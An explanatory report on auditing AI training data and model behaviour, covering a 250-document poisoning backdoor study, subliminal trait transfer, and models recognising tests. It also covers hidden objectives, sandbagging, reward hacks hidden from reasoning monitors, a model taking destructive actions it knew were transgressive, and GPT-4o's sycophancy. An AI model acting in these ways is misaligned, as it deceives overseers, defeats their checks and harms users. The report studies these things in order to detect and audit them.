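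Membership inference attacks also often mistake items that resemble a training example for training examples, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. An accused developer could use this weakness in court to discredit the accuser's expert.

Dataset inference combines weak signals from many texts. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) applied it to open models and distinguished the parts of a dataset used in training from parts held back. Each result had less than a one-in-ten chance of arising by luck, and they recorded no false positives. They suggested that writers in real disputes use their unpublished drafts as the held-back text.

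Zhang and colleagues object that a finished article differs from its drafts, and that publishing a text changes what other people write. Even if J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne, a model trained on fan sites and reviews but not the books would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version. The test would then wrongly indicate that the developer had used the books.

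Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) have since dealt with part of this objection. They generate artificial comparison texts in the style of the originals, correct for remaining differences between the two, and report few false positives in experiments. Authors therefore no longer need matching drafts. However, nobody has quoted or reviewed the artificial texts, so publication still affects the comparison. One can also reply that investigators do not need proof at the start. A membership test with an unknown error rate might help them decide which datasets to ask about, even if it should not decide the case.

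Publishers can obtain a known error rate by planning ahead. Suppose a newspaper draws one of 1,000 random codes and hides it in the source code of a web page. It later measures how predictable a model finds each of the 1,000 codes. If the developer did not train on the page, the model has no reason to favour the code that the newspaper drew. With $m$ possible codes, therefore,

$$P(\text{the drawn code ranks in the top } k \text{ by luck}) \le \frac{k}{m}$$

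If the code is among the ten most predictable, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1%. Readers never see the code, so they are unlikely to quote it, which avoids the Harry Potter problem. But this does not help a writer whose book developers copied years ago, and a developer's cleaning software may remove hidden text. The newspaper also needs access to the model's probabilities, which some companies do not provide.

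Proving that a developer did not use an item is even harder. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) studies how a developer could answer an accusation by constructing a training record that omits the disputed item. Under the identical-weights argument, such a record might match the model even if the developer did use the item. A convincing record has to date from training, and someone other than the developer has to be able to confirm that date.

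### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

The origin of data also matters for safety, because someone who reads the data may not be able to tell what a model will learn from it.

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, the teacher tended to give harmful answers. Its student gave such answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, even though the researchers had also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The effect generally disappeared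 when the teacher and student came from different base models.

An auditor who read those lists would have found nothing wrong. The auditor would have needed to know which model wrote them, and only a provenance record could show that.

The effect may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with small open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA saves compute by training a small addition to a model's weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. They found that traits transferred best when this addition was neither too small nor too large, and not at all when they trained all the weights. In Llama 3.1, they found no effect at any size of addition they tried.

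The instructions at the start of the conversation also mattered. In one case, the researchers trained a student model, Qwen, on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using instructions that called the student ChatGPT. When they asked for its favourite animal under the same instructions, 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves. Under Qwen's usual instructions, 0.9% did, compared with 8.9% before the training.

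These results make it less likely that traits will routinely spread this way when developers train all the weights of a large model. It is unclear whether they apply to the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect, because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works. The sensitivity to instructions can also mislead testers. Someone who tested the wolf model only under its usual instructions would have concluded that it had no special interest in wolves.

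### How 250 documents can plant a backdoor

Poisoning means deliberately planting harmful examples in the training data, whereas subliminal learning can happen by accident. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

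"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes an experiment in which 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents were added to the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 were enough at every model size tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

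The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an already trained chatbot to refuse harmful requests except those followed by the trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The study has important limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives later training to make the model helpful and safe. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

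Even so, an auditor could learn little from reading a random sample. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, which is 260 million documents if the average document had 1,000 tokens. About one in a million of those documents was poisoned. By the formula for contaminated vials, the auditor would have to read about three million documents for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. The auditor would also have to recognise it, which is easy with gibberish but harder if the attacker writes plausible prose.

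Testing the finished model is no easier, because a tester would have to guess the trigger. Audits can narrow the opportunities for tampering. An auditor can check who can edit the data between download and training, and whether the files still match the fingerprints the developer took on arrival. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. These checks come too late if the attacker changed the source before the download. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, and a developer's records would be in order even if it had downloaded an altered page.

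### What an auditor would ask to see

To check claims about data, an auditor would need the stored training set, the download logs, the licences and invoices, and the logs of any filters. The auditor has to check in both directions, as with the furniture company's sales and deliveries. The auditor could draw documents at random from the training set and trace each one to its source, the permission or legal exception that covered it, and the filter's decision to keep it. This could turn up a novel with no licence. The auditor could also work forward from the download logs and invoices, which could reveal a collection of books that staff downloaded but left off the list of datasets.

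Auditors need to test filters directly. If a developer says it respected websites' requests not to collect their pages, the auditor can pick some sites, look up what they requested on the day of the download, and see whether their pages are in the training set. To check a filter that removes dangerous documents, the auditor can rerun it on a sample of the original data and compare the results with the log.

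Comparing token counts can help an auditor check whether the stored training data is complete. Suppose the training log records one million steps of four million tokens each, or four trillion tokens in total. If the stored data contains only three trillion, the developer has to explain whether it used some data more than once or is missing a dataset. Matching totals would not prove that the developer trained on the stored data.

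An auditor can check that a developer did not use a particular book by searching the training set for it. Shen and colleagues describe more limited access, where outsiders submit a document and receive a yes or no. They note that the method's effectiveness depends on how long and distinctive the text is. A three-word headline will match thousands of pages, and a novel may appear only as quotations in reviews. The auditor and the developer therefore have to agree on what counts as a match before the search.

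How a developer acquired its data can matter more in law than whether it used the data. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and that September it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Authors' lawyers learned about the downloads from the company's documents and staff.

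Some facts do not appear in the files either. Shen and colleagues suggest that if a supplier misreports what it paid data labellers, the correction may have to come from the labellers. An auditor checking claims about pay would interview them without the supplier present.

### Proving which data produced the weights

An auditor can search a stored dataset thoroughly, but the model may have been trained on a different one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as any procedure a developer can use to convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights.

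Most such proposals build on an idea called proof of learning. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and records which data it used between checkpoints. The verifier starts from a checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Differences too large to be hardware noise suggest that the record is false.

Repeating every stretch of training would mean repeating the whole run, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out. For a large model, that could cost many millions of dollars. The verifier can save money by repeating only a random sample. Repeating 30 stretches out of 1,000 would take about 3% of the original computing cost. If the developer used undisclosed data in 100 of the 1,000, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If the developer hid a few books in a single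 stretch, the chance of including it is only 3%.

Choi and colleagues add two safeguards that take less computing. The developer commits in advance to the seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training, so that it cannot later pick a convenient one. The verifier also relies on the fact that models temporarily fit recent data unusually well. If a batch was used just before a checkpoint, as recorded, the model at that checkpoint should predict the batch better than it otherwise would. Checking this takes much less computing than training. In experiments, their methods caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those known from earlier work on proof of learning.

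The second safeguard is better at showing that the developer used the listed data than that it used nothing else, because the verifier has no unlisted batch to test. A small amount of extra data, such as 250 documents, is therefore the hardest to rule out. Developers may also refuse to hand over checkpoints and data that competitors would value. They could let a verifier work on their premises, as EU vehicle assessors do with confidential safety analyses, but the verifier would need a lot of computing power there, on machines that the developer does not control.

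### The EU's training-content summaries

The law asks for much less than this. Since 2 August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market have had to publish a summary of its training content. For older models, they have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain:

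- the large public datasets the developer used
- a general description of licensed and other private data
- the names of the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) and the period of collection
- the web domains that supplied the most content, meaning the top 10%, or fewer for small companies
- whether the developer used customers' data
- which AI models generated any synthetic data

The last item would help someone worried about subliminal learning. The template is less helpful to the novelist because it does not require developers to list individual works, and her own website would probably fall outside the top 10% of domains. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a particular site, but this is voluntary.

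Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) covers the summaries available in August, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. Many named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version. No developer had listed the domains it crawled, although the template asks for them. Some summaries used vague wording, such as saying the company "may" use a certain method to filter illegal content.

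In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab later counted 80 summaries and another 46 models that apparently lacked one. It graded each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. Pleias, a small French developer, received the top grade on both for one of its summaries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta mostly received a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. A good grade means a summary is clear and detailed. The lab cannot see the training data, so it cannot tell whether the summary is true.

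The Commission's AI Office can get closer to the data but has a narrow task. It may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly and, if not, impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But according to the notice, it will not check whether a developer used specific content. This limit rests on *Recital 108* of the AI Act, under which the office should monitor compliance "without verifying" the training data work by work for copyright.

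The office can demand documents, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that companies can be fined for misleading answers. In August 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules, including some that had published no summary, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. These requests could expose a false summary, but they are not routine checks of summaries against the data. The Commission is also reviewing whether rightsholders can find out enough about training data, and may propose legislation in early 2027 (MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026)).

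### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2026) explains that it covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 and requires developers to post a summary with 12 kinds of information. Developers must say where the data came from, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted material. Unlike the EU, California does not provide a template.

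xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law three days before it took effect. It argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and would violate its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). xAI appealed. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide to the case from a research group that supports the law, expected the appeals court to rule before the end of the year. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were working to comply. xAI itself has published summaries for some of its models under the EU rules, which ask for much of the same information.

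AB 2013 does not require anyone to audit what developers post. Shen and colleagues compare such disclosures with nutrition labels, which are also hard to enforce. A laboratory can check a nutrition label by measuring the sugar in the food, but no official can tell from examining a chatbot whether its training data was licensed.

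## Diesel cars and language models: products that can recognise a test

Measuring the sugar in a food works because the food is the same in the laboratory as on the shelf. But from about 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold around 11 million diesel cars that behaved differently in the laboratory than on the road. Their software recognised the official emissions test and kept the exhaust controls fully working only during the test.

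In this test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published schedule of speeds. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in September 2015 that the software recognised the test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

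### How road measurements exposed the software

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments measuring their emissions. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW stayed mostly within the limit, so the routes and instruments could not explain the Volkswagens' high emissions. Both Volkswagens passed when California's air regulator tested them in its laboratory.

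Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014 to update their software. Californian officials tested updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. They and the EPA then refused to approve the 2016 models without a better explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted what it had done.

US rules required manufacturers to describe any software that weakens emission controls in some conditions. Volkswagen left this software out of its certification applications, so an auditor who read them would have found nothing wrong. Inspecting the engine software could have exposed the deception. Security researchers later found that the software stored curves of distance against time for official test cycles.

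EU law also banned such software, with exceptions such as protecting the engine, but authorities approved cars on laboratory results and did not require manufacturers to explain their emission strategies. After the scandal, the EU added both kinds of evidence. From September 2017, new types of car also had to pass a test on public roads. For diesel cars, the road test at first allowed 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80, and from 2020 it allowed new types about 114, or 1.43 times the limit. Since May 2016, manufacturers have had to give the authority a confidential file that describes how the car controls emissions, when it switches strategy, and why.

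An authority can use the file and the road test to check each other. Volkswagen's replacement software, which the EU's Court of Justice considered in 2022, fully cleaned the exhaust only between 15 and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. The court ruled that such a restriction is unlawful if it applies for most of the year. A road test on a mild day would have shown nothing unusual. A tester who has read the file can choose a cold morning, and the measurements will also show whether the file is accurate.

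### How well language models can recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software did, so the company could have described it. A language model, however, can learn during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and its developer may not know which cues it relies on. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, which does not imply that the model is conscious.

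Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models recognise tests, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. They showed a model each transcript, asked it up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to have developed naturally, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then graded the models in the same way as membership inference attacks, by how often a test scored higher than a transcript of real use (a measure called AUROC, for which guessing gives 50%).

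The results ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family scored highest, and all three companies have since released stronger ones. Every model judged real transcripts written by Claude to be more like real use than those written by other models, so a study's results depend partly on which transcripts it includes, and that choice can change such rankings.

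These scores show what models can do when asked. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, separately counts how often models mention a test unprompted. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic found that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reported significantly more of these remarks in the later Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

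A developer can compare how often a model mentions being tested in safety tests and in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the model Beam did so about as often in its safety tests as on real users' prompts, except in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards. The report adds that a model may recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the activations of six open-weight models, with an AUROC above 70% for each.

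Models also suspect tests where there are none. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers told models that they were talking to real users, and the models still put the probability of a test at 15% to 55%. A model this suspicious might treat real users and testers alike, so evaluation awareness does not by itself show that test results are misleading.

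### Whether it changes their behaviour

There is evidence that language models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions such as withholding relevant information from its users. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but some of that fall may have occurred because the model recognised the tests. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning about being tested can reduce covert actions, and that removing such reasoning can increase them.

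Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A reader commenting on the post *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* mentions cases in which a model acted less safely because it concluded that it was supposed to pass a test of its ability to deceive.

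The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises a test and how much its behaviour then changes. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of the tasks it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. If it never suspects a test in real use, its rate there is 1%. The measured rate will be 0.55% if it recognises half of an assessor's tests, and about 0.15% if it recognises 95% of them. Running more of the same tests would reduce the random error in the measured rate but would not correct this underestimate.

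Anthropic has tried to measure the first of these two quantities using the model's activations. In its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading those activations reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the activations linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

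The same post includes a fair criticism: Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether to adjust the other test results up or down. One way to find out is to run the same tests while suppressing the activations associated with awareness. Li and colleagues cite several studies, including Anthropic's own on earlier models, in which such interventions changed safety-relevant behaviour.

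### Why passing every test cannot rule out a hidden objective

A hidden objective is an aim that a model pursues without disclosing it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides its objective during every test produces the same results as a model that never had one.

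Probability makes the argument more exact. Let $q$ be the chance that a model with a hidden objective would pass every test, and assume that a model without one certainly would. After a clean set of results,

$$\text{new odds of a hidden objective} = q \times \text{old odds}$$

Suppose an assessor starts with a 5% probability that a model has a hidden objective, and the model then passes every test. If such models always conceal their objective, $q$ is 1 and the probability stays at 5%. If half of them would have revealed it in at least one test, the probability falls to about 2.6%, and if 90% would have, to 0.5%. Adding tests helps only if they give the model new ways to reveal its objective. If every test contains the same cue that it is a test, a thousand of them may leave $q$ unchanged.

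Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot check it reproducibly, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it. Such a claim may still be true. They classify four types of claim by the evidence each one needs:

| Claim | Tests of behaviour | Evidence from model internals |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness stays within stated limits | Sufficient | Not needed |
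| The model has a certain ability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

The table has no row for the absence of a dangerous ability, although elsewhere the paper says that tests cannot establish this either. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) had already examined that case in *Declare and Justify*. A model's failure at a test task is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the same skill and the testers got the model to do its best. They think developers may be able to justify such assumptions when the risk is people misusing a model, but not yet when it is a model acting on its own, which might underperform deliberately or find a route that no human would. They propose that developers publish their assumptions and have outside experts review them. The published assumptions would be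 the nearest equivalent to Volkswagen's missing file, but they would describe the tests, because nobody can fully describe the model.

Seth and Sankarapu also reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks, comparing the access required for the evidence each one accepts with the access independent assessors can get. All 21 had a mismatch for at least one type of claim. They acknowledge that the comparison depends partly on judgement, because someone has to decide what access an assessor should normally be able to obtain. They checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text. Their claim that regulators already demand the impossible depends on this review, but the argument about concealment does not.

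They answer five objections:

| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Better tests and safety cases are enough, as in aviation | Aircraft failures are better understood, and physics limits the conditions in which aircraft operate |
| The study of model internals is too immature | This is why they propose a voluntary trial and no legal requirement |
| Evidence from internals may be just as fragile | Three separate methods should agree, and if the trial fails, regulators should ask for more modest claims |
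| Assessors mainly need better access | The access they get today mostly yields more tests of behaviour |
| Monitoring and restrictions can keep even a badly motivated model safe | This limits the harm but does not show what the model is like |

The last objection is stronger than Seth and Sankarapu's reply suggests. A customer usually cares about harm, so a system that blocks dangerous actions whatever the model's objective may be enough for a given use, much like the simple monitor that Rushby proposed for aircraft. The customer then relies on a claim about the monitor, which an assessor can test more easily than a claim about the model. Their reply does hold for a law about the model itself.

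Their proposed trial is also narrower than their argument. It would accept only claims of the form "the model reliably does X in context C", where an assessor can check X on held-out examples. The paper's example is a model refusing to give detailed help with biological weapons. A general claim that the model has no hidden objective would not qualify.

### An auditing game with a planted objective

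Researchers can estimate $q$ by hiding an objective in a model and asking others to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025. They gave a model the objective of getting high scores from reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training, by exploiting the graders' flaws even when users would not want this. One supposed flaw was that the graders gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate.

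They planted the objective in two steps. First, they trained the model on invented documents that described the flaws and stated that chatbots exploit them. Then they rewarded it for exploiting some of the flaws, and it began to exploit others that had appeared only in the documents. They also trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using a mixture of searches through the training data, analysis of the activations and probing conversations. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

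The result suggests that access matters, but it doesn't show which kind mattered most, because there were only four teams and the losing team had neither the weights nor the data. The training data was also unusually revealing because it contained documents that spelled out the objective. A model that developed an objective by accident might have no such documents in its training data, and subliminal learning shows that a trait can come from data that looks harmless. In that case an auditor might learn more by checking what the graders actually rewarded.

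### Automated auditors

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Researchers have therefore built AI agents that can investigate many models. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one of Anthropic's agents found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations at once.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This was an easy case, because the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. Three successes out of three are also compatible, at the 95% level, with an audit that catches only 37% of such models.

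The largest comparison so far is by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026). They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, and trained the models not to confess using one of two methods, which gave 56 models in all.

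The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It examined each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of another auditing program's conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
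| Chat, plus adjusting the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Some tools made the agent less successful by distracting it. Models with the honesty adjustment often confessed to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. In other cases the agent misread the right clue. Summaries of one model described the planted behaviour, growing enthusiasm over a conversation, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

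Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, the agent found 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learned them from documents. It found 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned them from demonstrations and been trained more strongly not to confess. In that group, no tool improved much on ordinary chat. This is a reason for caution about the 2025 game, in which the model learned its objective partly from documents.

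These rates cannot go straight into the formula for $q$. The agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour and always made ten guesses, so it never had to decide whether a model was clean. A better agent might do much more with the same tools, but Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviours planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually. AuditBench also did not give the agent any training data, so its results don't show how much auditing the process would add.

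### A training mistake that outsiders could not see

Some facts about training matter for safety but are hard to recover from the finished model. In October 2026, Google disclosed an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which presented the company's safety work on a new model.

Developers often grade models automatically during training, and a model may learn to earn good grades without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For instance, it may write code that passes the checks but does not work. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it partly to catch such shortcuts. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well.

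Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes this as a small run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning some of its hacks.

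If the signs are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Admitted hacks therefore fell from 89 to 80, so someone who received only the final model and counted admissions in its reasoning would probably have concluded that it was cheating less.

Outsiders know about the mistake because Google chose to describe it. An auditor could look for similar mistakes by checking which parts of a model's output each reward and penalty applied to. Google says it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. To test this, the auditor would take a sample of training runs and inspect the code and settings that staff actually used.

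Developers also rely on process evidence in their own assessments. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its tests. According to the report, the experience with earlier models and the tests each make such misalignment "unlikely" on their own, while the experiments and the training review each make it only "somewhat unlikely".

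Combining four kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one of them if they would not all fail for the same reason. But the company's experience with earlier models presumably rests partly on earlier tests, which those models might also have recognised. Separately written flight programs have the same problem when they fail on the same inputs. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

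### What model internals can add

Inspecting a model's activations can reveal things that do not appear in its output. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its activations indicated it recognised them as transgressive at the time. A tester who saw only the behaviour might have taken these actions for honest mistakes. The two problems need different remedies, because clearer instructions might prevent a mistake but would do less to stop a model from breaking a rule it already recognises.

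Auditors can also use a model's internals to decide what to ask it. In AuditBench, one model was sceptical of AI regulation when someone mentioned a specific law. With ordinary chat, the agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts. When it could see which concepts were active inside the model, it noticed features related to AI governance, asked about policy, and succeeded in eight. But with the helper model that wrote varied texts, it succeeded in 15 without any access to the internals. Overall, tools that used internals helped somewhat with the easier models and slightly reduced success with those trained more strongly against confessing.

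Results are better when researchers know exactly what they are looking for. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which simple classifiers caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be a problem in ordinary use. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 answers will produce at most 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in eleven will be correct. The classifiers would still be useful for choosing which conversations a person should read.

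A successful classifier also does not prove that the model uses the information the classifier detects. The activations may contain a pattern that usually accompanies deception but does not help produce it. Researchers can check by altering the pattern and seeing whether the behaviour changes, although the honesty adjustment in AuditBench shows that such alterations can also produce false confessions. Seth and Sankarapu want three methods to agree before anyone relies on them: classifiers, alterations of this kind, and comparisons of the model before and after safety training. Agreement would be weaker evidence if all three used the same unrepresentative examples.

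Researchers can train a classifier for deception by instructing a model to lie and recording its activations. They can't produce such examples for an objective that nobody has thought of. Outside assessors also rarely have the necessary access, so for now they mostly have to rely on the developer's account of what it found inside the model.

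## Updates: checking a product that changes after approval

Even an assessor who can study a model's internals examines only one version of the model, and the developer may replace that version the following week. In roughly the year after May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT.

The system prompt can change too, and so can the filter that blocks some requests and the router that decides which model or server handles each question. Test results hold only for the combination of parts that was tested, so someone has to check whether users are still getting it.

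### OpenAI's sycophancy update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

Automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as maths and coding generally gave good results. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they did not name sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and released the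 update.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared, because it counted the same kind of ratings that the model had been trained on. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

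By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then changed its release process:

- Problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (making things up) can now block a release.
- Testers' doubts can block a release even if the measurements look good.
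- Release tests include sycophancy.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI announces small updates too, with their known limitations.

A behavioural test could have caught this problem. For example, a tester could show the model the same poor business plan twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's, and count how often it praises only the user's. The tester would run this on both the old and new versions, because the change in the rate matters as well as the rate itself. If the rate rose from 10% to 15%, the tester would need roughly 700 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

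An audit that checked only whether staff had followed the release procedure would probably have found nothing wrong, since OpenAI ran its checks and made a deliberate decision. A better audit would have compared OpenAI's rules for model behaviour with its list of release tests, which would have shown that the tests omitted sycophancy even though the rules covered it. The auditor might also have heard the testers' doubts in interviews, but somebody would still have had to run a test to find out whether those doubts were justified.

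### Grok's edited prompts

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the edit had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes.

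xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the website GitHub, to add checks that would stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised edit for an incident in February. On that occasion, the prompt had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone.

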